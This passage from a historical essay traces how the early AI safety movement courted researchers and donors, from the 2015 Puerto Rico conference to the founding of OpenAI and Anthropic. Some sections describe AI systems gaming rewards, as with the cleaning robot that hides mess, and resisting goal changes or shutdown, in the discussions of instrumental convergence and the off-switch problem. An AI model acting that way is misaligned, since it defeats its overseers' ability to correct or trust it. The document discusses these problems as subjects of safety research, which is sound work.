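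Some sceptics did address the argument itself, and Brundage collected several of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that many people in many places contribute to innovation, so he could not see how one project would improve its own intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more spending on a technology reliably speeds up its progress, which a sudden leap in intelligence would seem to require. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, suspected that AI might hit a wall of growing complexity, which could also explain why whales, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. These serious objections were much harder to fit into a headline than the Mars comparison, so the public mostly heard weaker ones.

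A few critics questioned motives instead of addressing the argument. Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and writer, told Khatchadourian that the debate was "really about religion", and that one does not want to criticize other people's religions. Commenters in 2010 had feared almost exactly this response.

### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, worried about the effect on AI research. Its annual mock prize for the worst opposition to new technology was named after Ned Ludd, the legendary leader of the English workers who smashed mechanical looms. In December 2015 it published ten nominees, including the paper industry for resisting electronic labels and the states that had banned red-light cameras (ITIF 2015). The list also included "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse and, as a separate nominee, campaigners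 against killer robots.

The alarmists won the prize with 27 per cent of a month-long public vote. ITIF (2016) said that frightening stories distract people from the benefits of AI and could discourage public and private investment in it. Its president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Musk and Hawking. He conceded that neither was personally a Luddite and that it was hard to think of anyone who had put more into AI research than Musk, who had just helped to found the AI company OpenAI. But he said that talk of summoning demons "takes us two steps back".

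The vote is weak evidence of public opinion, because ITIF gave no turnout in its announcement and the people who vote in a think tank's contest are mostly its followers. ITIF also did not point to any grant or investment lost because of the warnings, at a time when, as Russell remarked, people were putting billions of dollars into AI. But AI researchers had reason to be touchy about warnings that could scare off funders. Their field had been through several "AI winters", periods when machines failed to live up to promises and funders lost interest. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, names the memory of those winters as part of the background to some researchers' hostility.

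Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, on a blog of the main professional society for computing, objected to the joke. It argued that the honest response to a distorted worry is to point out the error, and asked whether supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were Luddites too.

### Whether the ridicule did lasting harm

AI risk had its best year yet as a subject in 2015, which suggests that ridicule had not made it untouchable for scientists. Prominent researchers signed the open letter in January, academics applied for Musk's research grants rather than mocking him, and *Futures* published Brundage's favourable review in August. Most of the AI researchers who spoke to Karnofsky in confidence were also supportive.

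The publicity should not get all the credit for changing researchers' minds, because AI itself was improving quickly in the same years. Russell told Khatchadourian that nearly all his colleagues had seen progress they did not expect. That progress could have changed their minds even without Hawking's warnings. Researchers had also dismissed the dangers before the publicity began. When AI researchers met in California in 2009 to discuss the long-term dangers, there had been no headlines about demons to put them off, but one of the organizers said the mood was that the subject was interesting but "it's not going to happen".

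There was still some harm. Khatchadourian found in 2015 that the debate had become so polarized that researchers had difficulty taking a middle position in public. Bostrom felt this too. Speaking to AI researchers at the Royal Society in London that year, he began by assuring them that he was no Luddite, and he avoided talk of existential risk, so they heard a milder argument than the one in his book. One LessWrong reader thought that Ng's joke had pushed AI risk "very slightly" back towards being a weird problem for weird people, after the good press that Musk and Gates had brought it. That seems about right for a single joke, but there were many others.

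Rude remarks are poor evidence of lasting harm, since a field can grow while people mock it. Better evidence would be young researchers who wanted to work on AI safety but chose something else to avoid embarrassment, or funders and journals that rejected good work because of the subject's reputation. They rarely make their reasons public, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there were few. It would also help to know how many of the academics who applied for Musk's money first became interested because of the press coverage. If most did, the coverage did more good than the ridicule did harm.

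The ridicule continued. Brooks later told Martin Ford in an interview that he was not afraid of superintelligence "showing up anytime soon", since nobody had built anything nearly as good as an insect. In 2023, according to a text republished by The Living Library, Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, called the predictions of doom "preposterously ridiculous", and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, compared them to ghost stories. But by then the field was openly split, and Bengio, who had doubted Bostrom's argument in 2015, was among those giving the warning.

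## Winning over academics and AI researchers first

Because they feared ridicule, people in the early AI safety community wanted to start by persuading experts whose judgement others trusted. Professors and senior engineers could study the problem, publish on it and have their students work on it. Journalists and officials would ask these experts about AI, as they do on any technical subject, and would hear about the danger from someone they took seriously.

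The plan was vulnerable because officials who defer to experts will also defer to experts who are unworried, and in 2014 few AI researchers were worried about AI risk. It depended on persuading those researchers and on their then voicing their concern in public.

### A university press and a textbook author

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Until then, people studying AI risk had only conference papers, edited volumes and journalism such as Barrat's book. Brundage found Bostrom's book clearer and more rigorous than any of these.

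The book centers on two claims about goals and means that Yudkowsky had tried out on his audience of futurists. Bostrom gave them names and careful arguments, and professors could now cite or attack them without having to cite a blog. Under the orthogonality thesis, a mind as clever as Einstein's could have counting the blades of grass in a yard as its only aim. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, even that mind would probably have reason to stay in existence, gain resources and prevent anyone from changing its goal. Together, the two theses imply that a carelessly chosen goal is dangerous even if it sounds kind. Stuart Armstrong's example was an AI that keeps people "safe and happy" by sealing them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

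But Bostrom was a philosopher, and many AI researchers held that against him. David Krueger had gone into AI largely because he feared human extinction, and in 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, a leading centre of deep learning. Krueger (2026), in *Diary of a Doomer*, recalls telling his labmates over drinks that a superhuman AI would "eat the earth". They looked at him as if he were crazy, and seemed hardly to have thought about the question. Bostrom's book then annoyed nearly all the researchers he knew, who considered it ignorant speculation. Krueger believes they discussed the subject only because the press coverage made them want to defend themselves in public. If so, publicity achieved some of what the quiet approach was meant to achieve through private persuasion.

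Russell was harder to dismiss. He and Peter Norvig had written the standard AI textbook, and he raised the problem on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, before Bostrom's book appeared. MIRI partly credited his talks with colleagues at conferences for the new interest in technical work. But his textbook predated the rise of deep learning, and some of the younger researchers driving that rise saw him as old-school.

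### The closed meeting in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute spent much of 2014 preparing its Puerto Rico conference. Tegmark wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", as he puts it in *Life 3.0* (2017). He wanted the guests to agree on research that could start right away instead of arguing about how worried to be. He phoned many researchers himself, because he needed enough well-known guests to attract the others. The three founders of DeepMind, the AI company that Google had just bought, joined the organizing committee, as did Norvig and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

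The organizers banned journalists and imposed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal afterwards who said what. Tegmark traces the press ban to the day in October 2014 when Musk compared AI to summoning a demon. Musk had talked about space exploration for an hour and made the comparison at the very end, in answer to an off-topic question, yet most of the media reported nothing else. Tegmark concluded that journalists had a financial incentive to play up divisions, when he was trying to bring people of different opinions together. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the more diplomatic reason that the restrictions would make discussions "candid and constructive". According to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*, the organizers did not make the event public until it was over.

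The guests met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Sessions covered jobs, how and when people might build human-level AI, and legal questions such as who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone. Superintelligence took up one afternoon, under the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom, Musk and Yudkowsky among those on stage. The other sessions gave researchers who thought that subject silly plenty of reasons to come.

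Musk nearly withheld his money. He told Tegmark by phone on 27 December, "I don't think this is gonna work". He feared that a safety research programme would create a false sense of security, and that reckless researchers would carry on while only claiming to care about safety. Tegmark argued that it would bring the topic into the mainstream and get more AI researchers working on it. After the line dropped, Musk emailed an offer of $5 million over three years and wondered whether to make it $10 million. He announced the gift at the conference but left out the amount, because SpaceX was about to launch a rocket and its staff did not want a competing news story. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, pointed out that the AI researchers did not want media attention either.

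### The letter and the grants

Almost everyone at the meeting signed the open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI, which the press then reported in alarming terms. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's CSER, reported over 70 signatories on 11 January, the day Musk tweeted a link to the letter. The total later passed 8,000. Volunteers checked the names by hand and removed fake ones, including "HAL 9000" and "Skynet".

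Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known figures in deep learning, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Tegmark argues that after this, anyone who said that people worried about AI safety didn't know what they were talking about was also insulting the leaders of the field.

A signature on the letter did not show whether the signer thought extinction possible. The letter never used the word "extinction", and its most alarming word was "pitfalls". It asked only for AI systems that "do what we want them to do", a goal that applies to cars as much as to superintelligence. Oren Etzioni, who had called the fear of AI a "Frankenstein complex", was therefore able to sign it, as Yudkowsky did.

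The longer document attached to the letter was franker, though in technical language. A version appeared the following year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Krueger, who read the document at the time, picked out a passage on how a system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including its operators' attempts to switch it off. Few people noticed such passages. The *Popular Science* writer who mocked the robot headlines later added a note to his article admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

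Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, circulated that article on the research group's mailing list, along with a radio interview in which he played down the danger. Krueger replied that the document lacked a proper sense of urgency, probably by design, "to gain wider support". He also thought some distortion in the press was acceptable if it made people aware of the subject. The discussion drew 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Within weeks, then, a student in the field who already agreed with Bostrom had criticized the respectable wording.

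Musk promised his gift about a week before the researchers signed, but he presented it as a response to them. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. This version served the strategy better because it made a billionaire look like he was following scientific opinion.

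About 300 teams applied, asking for some $100 million, ten times what Musk had given. A panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37 teams to share $7 million, according to Fortune (2015). Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this. About a fifth of the total went to Bostrom's institute and its Cambridge counterpart, in a joint grant that Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) puts at £1 million. The rest went to people who had mostly never belonged to the AI safety community. Academics will apply for money without sharing the donor's fears, so the number of applications shows only that they no longer found the topic too embarrassing to seek funding for. Tegmark noticed that the press, which usually brought up killer robots, did not mention them when his institute named the winners.

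In January 2017 the institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar, California, where the guests voted on a list of principles for AI. The organizers kept only the 23 that at least 90 per cent supported. One calls for planning and mitigation of "catastrophic or existential risks" in proportion to their expected impact. Tegmark is sure that the Puerto Rico guests would never have adopted it, and takes its adoption as proof of how far opinion had moved in two years. The wording was stronger than "pitfalls", but a sceptic who puts the expected impact close to zero can accept the principle without doing anything. The guests included LeCun and Meredith Whittaker, who in 2023 would both scoff at predictions of doom.

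### Cleaning robots

The paper that did most to make safety an ordinary topic in machine learning was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three colleagues published in June 2016. Amodei and Steinhardt had both sat in on Karnofsky's 2013 meeting with MIRI, and the paper does for engineers roughly what Amodei had proposed there. Its subject is accidents, and its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The paper's five problems are all things that could go wrong with it:

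- The robot knocks over a vase because going around it would take longer.
- Its makers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or closes its eyes.
- It can't ask its owner about every object it finds, and has to guess whether a stray one is rubbish.
- While experimenting with mopping techniques, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It learned to clean offices, and habits that were safe there are dangerous on a factory floor.

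The robot threatens the vase for the same reason Bostrom's paperclip machine threatens humanity. The vase is in the way, and nobody told the robot to care about it. But readers can study the robot's problem without having any opinion about the paperclip machine. Amodei and his colleagues said they saw no need to invoke extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that doing so could make the discussion needlessly speculative. An engineer had to accept only that programs sometimes do what their makers asked for and not what they wanted, which anyone who trained neural networks had already seen. This removed most of the inferential distance that had made Muehlhauser's talks fail.

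Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley that August, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. One of its early projects turned the worry about shutdown into a small mathematical problem that graduate students could, and did, write papers about. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Acting immediately is worth 2 points on average. If the robot waits, and the owner reliably switches it off whenever the action would do harm, the average rises to 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone if it is unsure what its owner wants, but not if it is certain. The benefit of waiting also shrinks if the owner makes mistakes.

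In the two years after the Puerto Rico conference, researchers produced scores of technical publications on safety and held dozens of workshops, usually at mainstream AI conferences. Moshe Vardi, an AI professor at Rice University, joked to Tegmark that the meetings had become boring enough to show they had founded a proper field.

### How far acceptance went

In 2016, Grace's team surveyed AI researchers about their views without asking them to sign anything. The team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Respondents assigned probabilities to five possible long-run outcomes of machines that outperform people at every task. The median probability was 5 per cent for an "extremely bad" outcome, 25 per cent for a good one and 20 per cent for an extremely good one. Almost half wanted society to put more effort into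 reducing AI's risks, and 12 per cent wanted less.

These were quick guesses. When Grace's team asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents on average gave even odds of its happening within 45 years. When the team asked about the automation of every occupation, which should mean much the same thing, the answer was 122 years. People with a firm view of the future would not have changed their answer so much with the wording. Four in five of those invited did not reply, and they may have been less interested in the subject. Even so, the median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction was useful to the community, because critics could no longer say that only outsiders thought extinction possible. Larger surveys in 2022 and 2023, after years of papers and workshops, found that the share of researchers who wanted more work on safety had risen to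 around 70 per cent, but the median estimate was still 5 per cent.

Krueger, by then a doctoral student, saw something similar in person. In 2015 nearly everyone he argued with mocked him, but a year or so later researchers treated safety like any other speciality. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, and they would call that cool and describe their own work on computer vision. Krueger felt like a cult member whose listeners were politely changing the subject. Bengio, too, had moved from dismissing the concern to calling it valid and worth a few people's time, though not urgent. Meanwhile, some researchers began to resent talk of extinction as a distraction from the harm AI was already doing.

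Krueger's memories cover only the people he knew as a student, and he wrote them down after becoming a full-time campaigner, which would have made the early indifference look worse to him. But the survey is consistent with his account. Researchers had accepted safety as a legitimate subject for others to study, and very few concluded that they should change their own work.

The strategy assumed that policy would follow expert opinion, and it did. In October 2016, the White House published a report on the future of AI in which officials cited a consensus among industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. They concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

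### The 2023 statement and the price of respectability

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Krueger says he initiated it. This was very nearly what the strategy had aimed for. The most respected scientists in the field, whom nobody could call cranks, had signed a statement that used the word "extinction", which the organizers of 2015 had left out.

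It is harder to say how much of this the strategy achieved. Researchers had politely ignored the extinction argument for years, and then many of its new supporters came forward within six months of ChatGPT's release. Hinton and Bengio both explained that the speed of recent progress had changed their minds, and Krueger also credits language models more than any change in the field's culture. LeCun had read the same papers and signed the same letter in 2015, but he did not sign this time. My best guess is that the earlier work helped persuade some researchers more quickly once progress sped up. Bengio, for example, had argued about superintelligence for weeks in 2015 and had gone to Asilomar, so once he thought it might come soon, he already knew why that would be dangerous.

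Critics think this approach sacrificed too much. Their first complaint is that respectable wording hid the most important claim. For eight years, someone could read the field's letters and papers about pitfalls, accidents and broken vases without learning that some of the people behind them expected everyone to die. Readers who accepted the milder claim could feel that they had dealt with the matter. Krueger now campaigns for public awareness, and the podcast For Humanity advertises an interview with him as an explanation of why research alone won't save us.

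The complaint is a fair criticism of the 2015 letter, but less so of the strategy as a whole. Bostrom discussed extinction at length in a bestseller, and Grace's team used the word in a questionnaire, so researchers could easily find the stronger claim. A franker letter would also have drawn fewer signatures, probably without Etzioni's or LeCun's. But the organizers lost the chance to find out in 2015 who would sign a statement about extinction, and to debate it publicly while AI was still weak.

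The second complaint is that the strategy trained people for the companies building dangerous AI. Of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, John Schulman had already co-founded OpenAI, Paul Christiano went on to lead safety research there, and Amodei and Olah later co-founded its rival Anthropic. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a program could learn a task from people who repeatedly chose the better of two short video clips. They meant this as a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the same method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial rush into AI.

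Musk had worried about something like this in a phone call in December 2014. Defenders of the strategy answer that companies were going to build these systems anyway, and that it is better to have people inside who understand the danger. They can point to the 2023 statement, which would have carried less weight without the support of the companies' leaders. Neither side can show what would have happened otherwise. Without a respectable field of AI safety, the companies would surely still have hired many of these researchers for their skill with neural networks, but fewer of the researchers could have told themselves that taking the job would help reduce the risk.

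## Fear that warnings would start a race, and the founding of OpenAI

Some people in the community also feared that the plan to win over influential people could backfire if a rich or ambitious listener grasped how much AGI could matter and joined a race to build it. Predictions about publicity are usually hard to check, but Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI made the founders' private emails public, so readers can trace how several people went from worrying about AI to building it.

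### From a warning to a rival company

A warning about AI can lead its reader to start an AI company if the reader comes to hold five beliefs:

1. AGI is possible, perhaps within a few decades.
2. Whoever builds it first will have enormous power over everyone else.
3. Somebody will build it, whatever anyone does to prevent it.
4. The person or company most likely to build it is careless, or wants too much power.
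5. I would do it better.

Bostrom argued that AGI is possible and that the first superintelligence could decide humanity's future. Whether anyone can prevent this is partly a political question. A reader who thinks governments could act might campaign for a law, but one who thinks they can't may see no choice except to give up or join the race. Distrust of the front-runner then pushes that reader toward joining. Such distrust comes easily, because people who take the danger seriously will feel that AGI would be safer with them than with someone who dismisses it.

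Each new company also strengthens the case for starting another, because it gives onlookers one more likely builder to distrust and makes it slightly more likely that somebody will succeed soon. Even if every founder is sincere, together they can leave less time to solve the alignment problem. Very few founders are needed for this to happen, and a hundred readers who go into safety research may not make up for one who raises a billion dollars and hires the best engineers. States could reason the same way about their enemies, though that belongs to the separate fear of attention hazards, the harm done by drawing attention to a dangerous idea.

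### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, gave a talk at the Singularity Summit. He said that the brain learns by replaying its experiences during sleep, and that AI researchers should imitate it. His opening slide carried the logo of DeepMind, a company that nobody had mentioned in public before. According to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the talk was a pretext for getting one minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference.

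Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess, according to Business Insider's account of a *New York Times* story. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day, and later put in about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment. Yudkowsky had a part in the introduction, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's circle had alerted to the danger of AI, invested in two later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

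Hassabis already had a company when he arrived at the Summit, so he did not get the idea of building AGI from anyone's warning. Legg knew the warnings well and agreed with them, telling LessWrong readers in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. At the Summit the founders found an investor who took AGI seriously when hardly anyone else with money did. That investment may have been the most important result of any Summit. When Muehlhauser reviewed the results of MIRI's outreach in 2013, he counted donations and useful researchers, so he would not have included an investment in someone else's AI company.

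Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with LessWrong readers, described the strategy of the early 2010s in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He wrote that people working on alignment most wanted to avoid a race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so they thought it best to leave it alone, let it go slowly and get everything right, and avoid hype. In Alexander's account, Musk wrecked this plan by founding OpenAI.

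Alexander was writing with hindsight, and he makes the community sound more united than it was. MIRI was raising money at the time for a "Friendly AI team", which it hoped might build a safe superintelligence. The idea that somebody responsible should build it first therefore had supporters in Yudkowsky's circle long before Musk and Altman took it up. Nobody could enforce the plan to leave AGI to Hassabis and, after Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, to Google, so it held only as long as every rich person who heard the argument was content to go along with it.

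### The emails of 2015

In April 2026, Musk told a jury in Oakland that he had quarrelled with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who expected AI to bring about a utopia. When Musk raised the danger to humans, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes Musk as saying that OpenAI exists because of that insult. In the version given in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and answered, "An open-source nonprofit." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for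 AI at the time.

Page's account might differ, and Musk, who was suing OpenAI over its nonprofit mission, had strong reason to portray its founding as noble. But his story closely fits the pattern. He already believed that AGI was coming and would be decisive, and the quarrel gave him a reason to distrust the front-runner.

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. On 25 May he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" with many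 of the top fifty or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get pay comparable to that at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

The email contains most of the chain of reasoning in a few lines. Altman gave no reason for thinking that AI could not be stopped, and Musk did not ask for one. Altman also treated whether AI would arrive and when it would arrive as the same question. Even if an invention is certain to arrive eventually, its date can depend heavily on how many people are working on it, and that date matters most to anyone trying to solve alignment in time.

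A month later Altman sent a fuller plan for a lab that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". He suggested that five people govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar of eBay, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Musk, Gates and Altman had all publicly recommended Bostrom's book, and Moskovitz was about to become the main source of AI safety funding. The committee was never formed, but as a group its proposed members were unusually exposed to the community's arguments for billionaires and investors.

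In the same email, Altman advised holding back a letter on regulation until the lab was under way, then releasing it with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Both men had already called for some government oversight of AI, so they weren't hiding their views, but they put starting the lab ahead of the public appeal.

### OpenAI's first year

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, had drafted an announcement aimed at researchers, and hoped the lab would turn the conversation towards "humanity winning" instead of any one company winning. Musk also wanted a version for the general public, because he saw value in having people root for OpenAI. He thought the planned $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment.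 He promised to cover whatever others did not provide, and eventually gave about $38 million.

OpenAI was competing with DeepMind for staff before its launch was announced. On the morning of the announcement, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and asked to raise each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding researchers had accepted $175,000, and the day after the launch they got another $100,000. In an email to the new staff, Musk wrote that bigger organizations had them "outmanned and outgunned". By February 2016 he was telling Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would get "whipped" unless it hired the best people in the world.

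Critics inside the community saw the problem at once. Six days after the launch, Alexander published an essay questioning whether AI should be open. He argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing the research helps whoever is least careful. In January a correspondent sent the essay to Musk, adding that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, who replied that it would make sense to be less open as AGI got closer. Sutskever explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing would help with recruitment in the short term, and Musk replied "Yup" to the message.

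Within about a year, Musk worried that one of the founders' safeguards was slowing OpenAI down. He had helped choose its nonprofit structure so that nobody would be under pressure to profit from AGI. But in a 2016 email to a colleague at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, he feared that OpenAI was not on course to catch up with DeepMind and wrote that making it a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people felt less urgency. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) quotes the email, which came up at the trial.

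The founders then used their argument about Google against one another. By 2017 they agreed that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, and Musk wanted a majority of the shares and board seats in a new company. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, so they did not want a structure that would let Musk create one either. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman gave the jury a similar reason for founding OpenAI, saying that AGI should not be under one person's control "no matter how good their intents are". Musk left in February 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary the next year.

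### Anthropic

Safety-minded staff at OpenAI later came to distrust their own company, which had become the front-runner. Seven of its leaders left and formed Anthropic, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Dario Amodei, who had run OpenAI's research, became Anthropic's chief executive in 2021. In Musk's view, they left because they no longer trusted Altman's leadership. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also took part.

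The AI safety community has much closer links with Anthropic than with OpenAI, having supplied some of Anthropic's founders and a good deal of its early money. Karnofsky had also joined OpenAI's board in connection with Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. Someone at Open Philanthropy could reasonably have hoped that this would help steer an existing company. A critic could answer that the money and the board seat also made OpenAI look like a respectable place to work to young researchers.

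Anthropic showed some restraint at first. It was privately testing an early version of its chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not offer it to the public until the following March. By then ChatGPT had millions of users, and the delay had done little to slow anyone else. In 2023 Musk founded his own company, xAI, to compete with all of them.

### Musk's concession

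In a July 2026 video interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, Musk said that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic then came out of OpenAI, and that these steps had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026, transcript). He concluded that all roads lead to acceleration, and that people can either be sad about it "or join the club". He still saw a risk from AI and robots, but said that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it.

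Musk had self-interested reasons to say this. He competes with OpenAI, and The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) notes that he meant to appeal after losing in court two months before. Blaming the pace of AI partly on OpenAI helps his case against its leaders, and his claim to have set it all in motion is somewhat immodest. Still, he was admitting that his own remedy had made things worse, which people rarely do about their largest projects.

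His two claims are in tension, because if every path leads to faster AI, OpenAI made little difference. He also spoke only about OpenAI's effect on the race and did not say that Bostrom or anyone else had persuaded him to found it. The interview is therefore evidence that OpenAI sped up the race, but it leaves open whether warnings about AI led to its founding.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case on that ground, so the trial did not settle what had motivated him in 2015 either.

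### Whether the labs would have appeared anyway

Much of the race had nothing to do with warnings. In 2012 a neural network built by Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever, beat other image-recognition programs by a wide margin. Google bought their small company in 2013, and Facebook hired LeCun that year to run a new AI lab. Both firms wanted better products and could see that the method worked, so they would have spent heavily on neural networks even without Bostrom's warnings.

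DeepMind probably did not need the warnings either, although it needed Thiel or someone like him. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for a single conversation, so he would presumably have kept looking for money if it had failed. He might have raised less, or raised it later, when deep learning was already fashionable. Altman's memories suggest how hard it was to find support for work on AGI. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he said that in 2014 AGI was so far outside the mainstream that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an "AGI effort".

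OpenAI depended on the warnings much more. It had no product and no plan to make money, and its founders recruited people by telling them that AGI was coming and that it mattered who controlled it. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founding researchers, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, according to Brockman, and joined OpenAI for a fraction of that. An ordinary start-up would have struggled to hire such people for so little. Some of them surely came to work with other good researchers, but without the mission the lab would have been smaller or slower to get going.

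The effect on dates is harder to judge. Google had a capable conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it to the public, so chatbot technology was close even without OpenAI. OpenAI's main contribution was to release a chatbot first and show that millions of people wanted one. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited another year or several, until a different competitor pushed it to release one. The worried founders likely brought the commercial rush forward and added two or three serious competitors to it. Nobody can say how much sooner the rush came as a result, and estimates tend to follow people's opinions of the companies.

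### What Bostrom's book contributed

The case that *Superintelligence* influenced the founding of OpenAI rests mostly on Altman, though acting in line with a book after reading it doesn't prove that the book was the cause. He praised the book in February, and in May he sent Musk an email that starts from its premises. Both men also met Bostrom in 2015. Altman has credited Yudkowsky too. In early 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, and *The Spectator* quotes his description of Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who was by then calling for an end to such work, but what he said is consistent with the emails.

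One can also reasonably argue that Bostrom's book only gave Altman and Musk respectable reasons for something they already wanted to do. If Altman was telling people in 2014 that he wanted to start an AGI effort, he may have made up his mind before he asked Musk whether AI could be stopped. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates the quarrel with Page to 2013, whereas Musk told the court that it happened in 2015. If Isaacson is right, Musk had reason to distrust Google, the front-runner, a year before the book came out. People who found several companies also tend to think that the most important job in the world needs them. Musk might have found some other fault with Google even if Page had been more careful.

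OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, made a similar argument in court. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he implied that Musk's fears sharpened whenever somebody else was in charge, though he did not attack the fears themselves. When Musk testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, Savitt asked whether anybody else had ever said that this was the meeting's purpose. Savitt was paid to make Musk look selfish, but the emails about majority control partly support his argument.

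Fear and ambition probably both motivated the founders, who would have found it hard to tell the two apart. The argument about superintelligence could turn an ordinary wish to run an important company into a duty, and it could persuade researchers who did not care about Musk's ambitions to join. Bostrom's book warned that a race would tempt developers to skimp on safety, and it recommended collaboration. Musk and Altman accepted his account of the danger but ignored his advice, which suggests that even well-informed readers may not draw an author's conclusions.

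### Who heard the warnings

The general public was involved in almost none of this. Bostrom had written his book for scholars. Hassabis met Thiel at a conference Thiel was funding. Musk had joined DeepMind's founders at the closed meeting in Puerto Rico four months before Altman wrote to him. The decisive exchange was between two rich men by private email. Television viewers who learned about AGI could have worried, voted or written to a newspaper, but only a few people could have offered to cover a billion-dollar commitment.

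The fear of a race is at least as good an argument against quiet persuasion as against public outreach. The quiet approach targeted donors, company leaders and gifted researchers because they could do something useful with what they learned, but they were also the people best placed to build AGI. A donor who hears the case in private and concludes that nobody else can be trusted with AGI is much more dangerous than a schoolteacher who concludes the same.

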